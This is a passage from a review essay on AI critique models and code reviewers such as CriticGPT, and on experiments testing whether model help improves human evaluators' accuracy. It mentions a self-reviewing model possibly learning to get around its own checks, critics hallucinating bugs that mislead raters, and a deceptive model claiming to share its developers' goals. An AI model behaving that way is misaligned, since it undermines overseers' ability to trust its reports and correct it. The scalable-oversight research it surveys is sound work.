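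Contractors assisted by CriticGPT started from a form that already contained its comments. They more often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it than edited it or added their own. Their critiques were substantially more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of contractors working alone. CriticGPT by itself did not match this combination of comprehensiveness and accuracy at any setting of the search.

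The contractors seem to have contributed mainly by removing bad comments, though they left in some hallucinated bugs. This fits the idea that checking a stated flaw is easier than finding one. The preference rates don't suggest that the team's critiques were better overall than CriticGPT's. CriticGPT's critiques were preferred to those of unaided contractors slightly more often than the team's were, but the difference is within the margin of error.

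Another of the published samples shows why people might let a false comment through. CriticGPT reviews a program that encrypts a message. It mainly objects that the way the program imports its encryption library risks a mix-up with an outdated, insecure one, and that the program ignores the tag that would show whether someone had altered the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the critic's comments is a hallucinated bug, but do not say which. An evaluator can see in the code that the program discards the tag, but to check the objection about the import, she has to know or look up how the two libraries are named and installed. Reviewers who miss bugs because they do not know a library will also find it hard to reject false claims about it.

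The production version of ChatGPT had much more training than CriticGPT, so comparing the two is a poor test of the critic data. The researchers therefore trained another version of ChatGPT with data and compute closer to CriticGPT's. Even without the search, CriticGPT had higher recall and precision than this version on naturally occurring bugs. So training on inserted bugs improved the critic's performance on real ones.

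### Answers once rated flawless

Neither test set contains bugs that a model made by itself and the rater missed, which are the most important kind for RLHF. To look for such errors, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code, so they were unlike anything in the critic's own training.

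When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found the reported problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to "flawless" answers only 6% of the time.

The two groups of answers differ in more than whether the reviewer saw a critique. The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% applies to answers rated flawless in general. Part of the difference may arise because CriticGPT picked out worse answers, which a careful second reviewer might also have marked down without help. The critique may also have drawn the reviewer's attention to a flaw, or persuaded the reviewer that a minor flaw was serious. Showing another group of contractors the flagged answers without the critiques would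 have helped to separate these effects.

A company that wants to clean up its ratings may not care which effect is larger. The critic found a group of supposedly perfect answers, and reviewers judged that about one in four had a serious problem. The critic did even better when the researchers used the reward model to choose which answers to review first. Answers with highly scored critiques were more likely to have a real problem, and those critiques contained fewer hallucinated problems.

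### How often a flag is right

In the other 76% of cases, the critic had raised a problem and the reviewer did not find one that substantially lowered the rating. Many false alarms are to be expected when most answers are sound. Here is an illustration with invented figures. A critic flags 80% of flawed answers and 30% of sound ones, and an evaluator has 1,000 answers to judge:

| | 40% of answers are flawed | 5% of answers are flawed |
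|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 400 | 50 |
| Sound answers | 600 | 950 |
| Flawed answers that the critic flags | 320 | 40 |
| Sound answers that the critic flags | 180 | 285 |
| Share of flags that are right | 320/500 = 64% | 40/325 ≈ 12% |

The critic is equally good in both columns, but in the second there are far more sound answers for it to flag by mistake. If *p* is the share of answers that are flawed, *r* the share of flawed answers that the critic flags, and *f* the share of sound answers that it flags, then:

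share of flags that are right = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This matters for any forecast of critique assistance, because *p* falls as generators improve. To keep its flags right 64% of the time when only 5% of answers are flawed, the critic would have to flag about 2.4% of sound answers instead of 30%. The example also favors critics, because it counts any flag on a flawed answer as right, even if the written critique describes a bug that does not exist.

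McAleese and colleagues used only buggy programs in both of their main test sets. They could therefore measure *r* but not *f*, because the critic had no bug-free programs to flag. They did record how often critiques contained hallucinated bugs, but only on programs that also contained a real one. An evaluator who reads one true comment and one false one can still reach the right verdict on a buggy program. If the program is bug-free, the false comment may be the only evidence she has.

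Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often models accept buggy programs and reject correct ones. They asked five models whether programs met their requirements, using one correct and one buggy program for each of more than 700 tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of the buggy programs and rejected 26.2% of the correct ones when it had to answer only yes or no. When it also had to explain any objection and fix the program, it accepted no buggy programs but rejected 73.2% of the correct ones.

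If 5% of programs were buggy, these rates imply that about 16% of GPT-4o's rejections would be right with the short prompt and only about 7% with the long one. A test on the buggy programs alone would have shown the long prompt to be a small improvement. The change of prompt had a much weaker effect on some other models, raising Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rejection rate for correct HumanEval programs from 26.2% to 36.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 25.6% to 34.1%.

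Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. Of these, 48.2% described the program's logic as wrong or incomplete, often without giving an input on which it would fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that was not in the task. Complaints about style or speed were comparatively rare. Most of these false alarms were therefore hallucinated bugs rather than nitpicks, and an evaluator would have to work through the program to dismiss one.

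These models are no longer the newest, and the study scored verdicts rather than critiques, so the exact rates may not apply to current critics. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models on code that describes computer chips and found the same problem. The models missed few bugs but rejected 21% to 22% of correct designs.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what they cost. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, propose a rule for OpenAI's later code reviewer. A reported bug is worth showing to a person if this quantity is positive:

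P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, again with invented figures, that missing a real bug wastes an hour, checking any report takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. If 64% of reports are right, the critic saves 31.6 minutes per report on average. If 12% are right, it wastes about two minutes per report. The break-even point is about 15%.

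In RLHF, a false alarm can also put an error into the training data. OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems.

### Artificial bugs and short programs

McAleese and colleagues regard the difference between inserted bugs and the errors that models naturally make as a key weakness of their work. Without the search, CriticGPT tended to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs it was trained on.

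Later benchmarks suggest that artificial bugs can make critics look better than they are. In *RTLReviewBench*, the models missed 28 of 504 bugs that a language model had made when writing a chip design, but only 9 of 504 that the researchers had made by small mechanical changes. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), which compares five models as reviewers of proposed software changes, reports a much larger gap, with F1 92% lower on real bugs alone. The artificial bugs in that comparison were short, familiar and unambiguous, unlike the real ones. *RTLReviewBench* is better controlled because both kinds of bug occurred in the same designs.

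CriticGPT's inserted bugs were also different, because people made them, using a critic to check that they were subtle, and other people found them harder to catch than natural bugs. The later results therefore give us reason to distrust the inserted-bug scores as estimates of its performance on real code, but we can't use them to work out how far off those scores are.

McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs, hoping these would be closer to the mistakes models actually make. Researchers have since tried versions of this to train models to repair code. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model earns the highest reward for inserting bugs that another agent can fix only rarely. This keeps the bugs difficult but solvable, though not necessarily realistic. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) reports that a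 model rewarded only through the results of program tests can drift towards unrealistic bugs, and addresses this by tying the training to a reference collection of bugs. A team that wanted realistic bugs for a critic would probably need such a collection too, and would still have to find out what errors models naturally make.

The programs were also short. The answers in CriticGPT's training data averaged 300 to 400 tokens, and the researchers kept only the largest block of code from each. The critic never had to work with several files or navigate a large project. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, the models' F1 was 15 times lower on large changes, so success with short programs is weak evidence about long ones. OpenAI conceded that some tasks may be too complex for even an expert with a model's help to evaluate correctly. McAleese and colleagues add that a single critique may be much weaker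 than a longer exchange, such as a debate between models, in which the problem is explained to the evaluator over several steps.

CriticGPT was meant to help people produce ratings that would train a better model, but OpenAI's researchers never tested whether it did. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it said it was starting to bring similar models into its rating work. In December 2025, Trębacz, who had also worked on CriticGPT, and colleagues wrote that it had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They instead deployed a reviewer that could search a whole project and run its code.

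## AI code reviewers in working software teams

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared project as a pull request, which colleagues review before merging it into the code. The reviewer that OpenAI deployed instead of CriticGPT comments on pull requests. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day for outside users, as well as every one inside OpenAI.

An AI code reviewer can succeed in three ways. Code authors may accept its comments, meaning that they change the code in response. Its comments may prevent bugs, but only if an author fixes a real bug that nobody else would have caught in time. It may also help the human reviewer make a better decision about whether to merge the change. Acceptance is by far the easiest to count, but it is weak evidence of the other two.

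### Why OpenAI put precision first

Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall to keep false alarms down. They argue that a slow or noisy reviewer protects nobody because programmers will bypass it. *CR-Bench*, a benchmark from the software company Nutanix, gives some outside support for this. Its first version (2026) reports that engineers who had used commercial reviewers complained that noisy comments slowed their work and discouraged adoption. Users of OpenAI's reviewer can shift the balance between recall and false alarms with written instructions, which can ask for anything from "only the most critical and certain problems" to "as many findings as possible".

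The team makes the opposite choice for automated checks during training. No one has to read their results, so false alarms do less harm, and the checks can use extra information about the task. A deployed reviewer often has to infer what the programmer intended. It may therefore report fewer bugs than the company's models can find.

Most earlier tools gave the model only the diff, the list of changed lines, which does not show whether unchanged files depend on a function's old behavior. People who evaluated GPT-5's reviews of open-source code found that when it saw only the diff, it made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. Access to the whole repository and the ability to run code helped it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved results further.

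Pull request authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 53% for pull requests written by people and 46% for those written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Trębacz and colleagues take this to mean that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's code. But as they reduced its computing time in a test on known bugs, its recall fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, and the researchers say they have no clean way to measure whether it is learning to get around its own checks.

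These are OpenAI's own figures, and they mainly measure acceptance. The company's only evidence on prevention is a report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes, with no numbers or comparison group. OpenAI warns that teams might treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, but it did not measure human verdicts.

### Professional reviewers in a controlled experiment

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring human judgment. The researchers recruited 29 developers, 28 of them working professionals, and analyzed 72 reviews of 12 small programs containing 48 inserted flaws in total. Developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch, a third starting from a review by GPT-4, and a third starting from a review that named every inserted flaw. The researchers wrote these last starting reviews themselves but told the developers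 that a model had.

| | No review given | GPT-4's review given | Perfect review given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review, mean | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Inserted flaws found, typical review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Minutes per review, mean | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Confidence in the review (1 to 5), mean | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

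Developers reported more issues with GPT-4's help, but not more of the serious ones. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and gave the inserted flaws an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional findings 1.6. The help did not save time either. Reviews tended to take longer with it, probably because developers had to read and check the comments, though the differences in time were not statistically significant.

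The developers also tended to look where the model pointed. GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the inserted flaws on average, and developers who had these reviews found about half, so they added very few of their own. Developers working alone also found about half. If they had searched just as hard when given GPT-4's review, and the two sets of findings had been independent, they would have found roughly 1 − 0.5 × 0.58 = 71%. That estimate is too high because people and models both find the easy flaws, but part of the shortfall probably came from developers searching less. One flaw that GPT-4 missed was a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16. Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code first and read the model's comments afterwards.

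The experiment was small. The 95% interval for the effect of GPT-4's review, calculated from the standard error in the researchers' regression, runs from roughly halving the odds of finding an inserted flaw to roughly doubling them. GPT-4 was also much weaker than current reviewers, and most of the flaws concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code, rather than wrong behavior. The results for the perfect review show that people will accept good comments, but that review contained no false ones to reject. The developers also wrote their reviews without deciding whether to merge the code, so even this experiment measured the flaws they found and not their verdicts.

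### What acceptance rates leave out

On average, developers in that experiment kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. A company that tracked only acceptance would have considered this a success, even though the developers found no more of the inserted flaws than they did without help.

Acceptance also depends on how a team uses the tool. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 22,000 comments by 16 AI review tools in 178 repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. How often comments led to changes varied widely. Programmers were more likely to act on short comments, comments that included code, and manually requested reviews. People who request a review are presumably ready to act on it, so a high rate for requested reviews does not necessarily mean the comments were better.

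Researchers must also decide what counts as acting on a comment. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) counts a suggestion as adopted if a later edit in the same pull request changes the exact line it refers to. The adoption rate therefore includes edits made to that line for other reasons and leaves out fixes made elsewhere.

Some published "precision" figures are really acceptance rates. According to CodeAnt AI, which sells a code reviewer, the company Martian's Code Review Bench defines precision as the percentage of comments that lead to a code change. Greptile, another vendor, reported leading that benchmark on 30 July 2026 with 76.2% precision and 50.6% recall (Butler, 2026, *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark*). The 76.2% is therefore the share of Greptile's comments that led to a code change, not the share that described real bugs. Qodo, a third vendor,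 points out that comments acted on are only a proxy and that the tools in Martian's online ranking work on different mixes of repositories.

A reviewer can score well by making easy, agreeable comments. Earlier studies summarized in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that AI reviews of agent-written code focus more on style than on deeper concerns. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the second version of Nutanix's benchmark, tested nine systems on 174 pull requests, each known to have introduced a particular bug. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the bugs. GPT-5-mini found 33.7%, about as many as GPT-5.2, although its rate of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower.

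Language models judged usefulness in that test, so the 78.0% is not an acceptance rate. But authors would probably act on many of these comments, and the team would still miss most of its bugs.

*DeputyDev* (2025), written by the developers of the AI reviewer of the same name, reports that code reviews took less time in a controlled trial with over 200 engineers. A shorter review may be more efficient or just less careful. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), nine developers used an AI reviewer for fifteen days. Four thought it saved them time, and two complained of factually incorrect reviews.

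### Benchmarks built from known bugs

Researchers have started to collect pull requests that are known to have introduced bugs, to find out what AI reviewers miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, presents CRBugBench, the largest of the recent collections described here. It has 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source repositories and 800 from two repositories at one large company. A human reviewer caught the bug before the merge in half of the open-source cases, and someone reported it afterwards in the other half.

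The agents did not know whether a change contained a bug, and they ranked their findings by severity. The researchers then checked whether the known bug appeared among the first few. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5, five months apart, the results on open-source code improved a great deal:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per review | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Known bug is the first finding | 36% | 42% |
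| Known bug is among the first five | 48% | 72% |
| … for bugs that people caught before the merge | 59% | 80% |
| … for bugs that people reported after the merge | 36% | 64% |

Much of the improvement came with longer reviews. Opus 5 reported nearly three times as many findings, but the share of bugs it put first rose by only six points. Some of its other findings may have been unrecorded bugs, and some were presumably false alarms. CRBugBench doesn't measure precision, so it can't show how much extra checking an evaluator would have to do to get the higher recall.

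The last row matters most for prevention because it covers bugs that human reviewers had let through, while the 80% in the row above is for bugs that people caught anyway. Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of all the bugs, which is the 50% that people caught plus 64.2% of the other half. This assumes that people would search just as thoroughly after seeing the agent's findings, and that they would recognize every correct finding. The experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives reason to doubt the first assumption.

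Dividing code review between people and agents may still be worthwhile. After adjusting for other differences between the cases, the researchers found that people were relatively better at catching maintainability problems, and agents at catching severe bugs.

Agents did much worse on the company's private code than on open-source code, with recall up to 25.5% lower. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source code, but this difference explained only a fifth of the gap. The private code also required more knowledge of the project. It was certainly absent from the models' training data, whereas the models may have seen some of the open-source bugs and their fixes. Results on public code may therefore overstate how well agents would perform for many working teams.

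AI reviewers can also miss security bugs. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, University of Illinois, 2026) tested eight models on 265 changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. A finding counted only if it explained the actual cause. Recall ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-6 sol found 76.2%, up from 55.8% for GPT-5.6 sol with the same tools.

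In 68% of the misses, the model flagged a file that contained the flaw but described the problem incorrectly. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a reference to memory that the program would later free. All eight models flagged the right file, but four said the memory was leaked (never freed), and the GPT models described a logic error. An evaluator who checks for a leak and finds none may dismiss the comment, but she may also notice the real flaw while checking.

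This benchmark doesn't measure precision either. It includes a repaired version of each change, and no model was credited with finding the flaw in the repaired code. But the researchers caution that this result doesn't show how often the models raise false alarms or whether they wrongly repeated the old complaint.

Other benchmarks give lower figures. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns human reviewers' comments into tests, and reports that tools including Codex and Claude Code identified only about 40% of the issues. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which scores precision as well as recall, follows pull requests through several rounds of discussion and revision. The two existing review tools it tested had consistently low recall, and some models were so cautious that they missed many defects. As with other critique benchmarks, these figures can't be combined to show a trend, and they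 don't measure whether anyone fixes the issues a critic finds.

### More code and less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how human code review has been changing at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked them to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers, mainly at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, analyzed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of new pull requests as AI-authored.

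Compared with early 2025, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before.

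A silent approval might come from someone who read the code carefully and agreed with the AI reviewer, or from someone who barely looked. Both look the same in the company's records, so the study provides little evidence about the quality of human verdicts.

At the company, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were not especially likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-authored code. The researchers interpreted this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But counting undone changes misses many defects, and the share can fall because the total number of pull requests is growing. The company also had no comparable team working without AI review, so these results do not show that the AI reviewer prevented bugs.

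Reviewers at other companies are under pressure too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by June 2026 human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests written with AI, and to 46% on the others. At Meta, the amount of code in each human-submitted change more than doubled in a year, and reviewers got to a smaller share of changes in time. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), the company's own account, describes the system it introduced in response. The system scores the risk of each change, reviews it with a language model and other automated checks, and merges those that qualify, with the AI review replacing a human verdict.

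## Experiments on whether assisted people judge more accurately

Company records rarely show whether a reviewer's verdict was right, so researchers need tasks with known answers to compare the accuracy of people's verdicts with and without help. In several of the experiments below, people received a conversation with a model, an argument for the model's answer, or quotations from websites instead of a written critique. These experiments are still relevant to critiques because participants had to decide how far to trust a model that was sometimes wrong.

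### Choosing the better of two answers

Before Saunders and colleagues turned to counting flaws, they had contractors choose between two summaries. They treated the combined judgment of five unaided people as the truth, and hoped that one person with critiques would match it more often than one person without. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, but those written by models did not. Contractors compared summaries faster with assistance, but detecting effects on accuracy took so much labeling that the researchers gave up the design.

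The result for human-written critiques suggests that a good enough critique can improve an evaluator's judgment of a summary, and that the critique models of 2022 were probably not good enough. But a human-written critique also gives the evaluator a second person's opinion. If accuracy is measured by agreement with a panel of similar people, that opinion may raise the evaluator's score whether or not the panel is right.

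A panel can also hide part of a critic's benefit. Suppose that each person picks the better summary 75% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. A majority of five then picks it about 90% of the time. If an evaluator is right with probability *a* and the panel with probability *q*, then:

agreement = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

Critiques that raise an evaluator's accuracy from 75% to 85% would raise her agreement with the panel only from 70% to 78%. In practice, people also tend to make the same mistakes, so when a critic helps an evaluator avoid a mistake the panel made, her correct answer counts as wrong.

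McAleese and colleagues had better ground truth in their experiment with competition programs, because tests had established which program in each pair worked. Critiques did not significantly help contractors, who could not run the code, pick the working program.

The researchers blamed the mismatch between the many samples used to produce each pair and the critic's single attempt at each program. They needed many samples because they used problems that ChatGPT rarely solved, so that the choice would be hard for a person with 20 minutes. They did not study the effect of giving the critic much more computation.

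False complaints may have mattered too. The passing program had no bug that the tests could find, so a critic that reported a serious bug in it was probably wrong. Suppose a critic reports a serious bug in a share *r* of the failing programs and a share *f* of the passing ones. An evaluator who believes every report, and tosses a coin when the reports favor neither program, chooses correctly in this share of pairs:

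(1 + *r* − *f*) / 2

If, for illustration, *r* is 60% and *f* is 50%, she is right 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. If she could recognize every false report, *f* would effectively be zero and she would be right 80% of the time. The critic's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how well she can check its reports, which is hard when she can't run the program.

McAleese and colleagues still expected this kind of experiment to become informative. The contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, so a capable critic could improve it considerably. They had also found that, with enough computation, they could produce pairs of programs in which people struggled to identify the one that worked, even though the tests could identify it.

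### Conversations with an unreliable model

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported a much more encouraging result in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. To study it with the models of 2022, they proposed tasks that specialists can do but that those models and unaided laypeople cannot. The specialists supply the right answers, and the experiment tests whether laypeople get closer to those answers with the model's help.

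The experiment used two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, which tests factual knowledge, and QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension and which participants had to answer under a time limit. Participants could chat with a language model that was not fully reliable. They did substantially better than either the model alone or participants without the model, although the researchers considered a plain conversation a trivial form of oversight.

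Participants reported strategies such as cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, examined the conversations and doubted that such strategies explained the result on MMLU. Participants had sent the model an average of 4.52 messages when they ended up with the right answer, compared with 5.60 when they ended up with the wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.61 and 5.80. Participants who restarted the conversation, which can show whether the model repeats its claims, were also less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them.

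Conversation length is weak evidence for this, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. Cross-examination could therefore have helped even though it was associated with wrong answers. There was no such pattern on QuALITY, and Recchia and colleagues accept that their explanation does not cover that task, where people and the model may have had different skills to contribute.

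But the strategy they describe would beat the model without any evaluation of its arguments. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions and defers on the rest. If *k* is the share she knows and *m* is the model's accuracy, then:

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*

Suppose a person knows the answer to a fraction *k* = 20% of the questions and accepts the model's answer on the rest. With a model that is right 75% of the time, she scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%. With one that is right 95% of the time, she scores 96%. Her advantage over a model with accuracy *m* is *k*(1 − *m*), so it shrinks from five percentage points to one as the model improves, though she knows as much as before.

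The calculation assumes that she is never wrong when she feels sure, and that the model is no more likely to be right on the questions she knows. If she is right on only 90% of the answers she feels sure of, the result changes:

| | Model right 75% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept the model's answer | 75% | 95% |
| Overrule it when sure, and always be right | 80% | 96% |
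| Overrule it when sure, and be right 90% of the time | 78% | 94% |

In the last row, a strategy that helps with the weaker model hurts with the stronger one. A person who knows only what the model also knows starts with no advantage.

An experiment can therefore meet both parts of the accuracy test even if the human contributes only some facts that the model lacked. This helps anyone who just wants right answers, but the result is a poor guide to how well people could oversee later models, which will lack fewer facts. To find out whether people can judge a model's arguments, researchers need questions on which the participants know almost nothing.

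### Overruling a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues chose such questions for their own first study. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. The researchers had already asked the model each question directly, and they arranged the questions so that its answer was right on exactly three of each participant's four. (They name GPT-3.5 as the model in some parts of their description and GPT-4 in others.)

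Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then questioned the model for as long as they liked and gave a new estimate, taking a median of about seven minutes per question. They could not look anything up. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and suggested the strategies that had seemed to help Bowman's participants. Half of the participants also saw two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before the conversation.

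The researchers predicted that people assisted by the model would be more accurate than the model alone, but the model alone was more accurate. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after conversing with the model, compared with 75% for the model alone. The four-point difference is statistically significant.

Each participant had one question on which the model's answer was wrong, or 192 in all, and participants got 72 of these right. It follows from the overall accuracy that they got about 82% of the other questions right:

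| Model's original answer | Share of questions | Participants right | Effect on accuracy, compared with accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 75% | about 82% | −13 points |
| Wrong | 25% | about 38% | +9 points |

They did distinguish between right and wrong answers, since they rejected the wrong ones about twice as often. With this model, that was not enough. If an evaluator overturns a share *v* of the model's wrong answers and mistakenly rejects a share *w* of its right ones, she beats the deference baseline only if:

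*v* / *w* > *m* / (1 − *m*)

To judge more accurately than someone who accepts every answer, an evaluator checking a model that is right 75% of the time has to overturn its wrong answers at more than three times the rate she overturns its right ones. For a model that is right 95% of the time, she has to overturn wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate. If she mistakenly rejects just 3% of that model's right answers, she needs to catch 57% of the wrong ones to break even. Assisted people can therefore be fairly good at noticing errors and still do worse than someone who accepts everything.

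The 72 successes also slightly overstate how well people caught errors. In 20 of them, the model had given the researchers the wrong answer but supported the right one in conversation with the participant, who may simply have believed it. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Most of the remaining 12 apparently came from luck or mistakes in recording an answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would work poorly against a skilled deceiver or a model with mistaken but consistent beliefs.

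Reading arguments for both answers did not significantly raise participants' overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them. Only the participants without the arguments did significantly worse than the model. But the arguments clearly improved accuracy when the model's original answer was wrong, and they did not seem to reduce it when the model was right.

This is the study's most important result for critics, because an argument for the other answer works much like a critique of the model's answer. The result is promising but not yet established, because the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. However, participants who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answers, which were usually right, so their stated probabilities were less accurate on average than other participants'.

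Recchia and colleagues compare their result with a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which used weak language models in place of human evaluators. In both studies, arguments for both sides improved accuracy when the stronger model was wrong but gave no consistent advantage overall. In Kenton's study, the arguments also lowered accuracy when the stronger model was right, which did not happen with the people in Recchia's study.

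The researchers also promised some participants a £6 bonus if a model that copied their questioning strategy gained at least ten points in accuracy. The promise made no significant difference. The best strategy raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75% to 84.9% on a set of similar questions, just short of the target. It used unusually long exchanges, and the researchers think it worked by giving the model more steps in which to revise its answer, rather than by exposing false claims.

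### Research that makes people surer of wrong answers

Participants in the first study had little time and no way to check what the model told them, so Recchia and colleagues removed both limits in the second. They recruited 106 freelancers who had done well in a shorter version of the task and gave each 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, again knowing that it was usually but not always right. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI. Half also received research guidance from GPT-4, a list of up to about six points to look up to verify its answer.

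People with the guidance were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so even after sixteen hours of research each, people were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer unread.

A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI output, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50.0% and 58.3%. Ten people are too few to show that GPT-4's answers made anyone less accurate. But the top scores show that a determined person could find most of the answers online, so a lack of available evidence doesn't explain the others' lower scores.

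Part of the explanation is that doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports one's existing beliefs. A related tendency, automation bias, is to assume that a machine is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Participants who initially believed GPT-4 was probably right may have become more confident each time one of its claims checked out, even if the claim had no bearing on which answer was correct.

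For example, one question asks which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differ in one word, which is *klaku* in one and *krixa* in the other. GPT-4 chose the sentence with *klaku*, explaining that *krixa* means "scream". Its guidance sensibly suggested looking up both words, but it also suggested checking whether the opening words mean "At the funeral, I". Both sentences open with the same words, so confirming this doesn't help a person decide which translation is better.

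Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the point exact:

odds after the check = odds before × P(result if the answer is right) / P(result if the answer is wrong)

If a model is right 75% of the time, the odds that an answer is right start at three to one. Checking a claim in the answer should change those odds only if the claim would check out at different rates for right and wrong answers. A useful critique names a claim for which those rates differ by a large factor. Much of GPT-4's guidance did not do this. Experts thought that only about 40% of its suggestions, and half of those it marked as high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, though, usually at least one of its suggestions could have led a non-expert in a useful direction.

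The guidance may even have done harm. Among the 67 people in the first wave of the experiment, those who had it did significantly worse than those who did not (72% versus 74%). The difference disappeared among the 39 people in the second wave, who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer and could research for longer. The second wave was small and also had different instructions, so it is unclear which change mattered, if any did. Even with the bonus, people became more confident in wrong answers after their research.

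Hiding the model's answer would not necessarily prevent this. Recchia and colleagues warn that an evaluator who can guess what a capable model would answer may be biased towards that answer before receiving any help. Their example is someone who must decide whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to share its developers' goals. She knows what it claims and may already trust it because it has been right about so much else.

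### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments compared more kinds of assistance than any others in this section. Three specially trained raters had checked each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, and their majority view was treated as correct. The assistant, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, broke a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that reached the most common verdict.

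The assistant's overall accuracy of 87.7% fell to 60.5% on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. On those sentences, the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving the 280 sentences to people and accepting the model's verdict on the rest gave 89.3%. The gain is easy to reconstruct. If people decide a share *s* of the cases, then:

gain over the model = *s* × (people's accuracy − model's accuracy on those cases)

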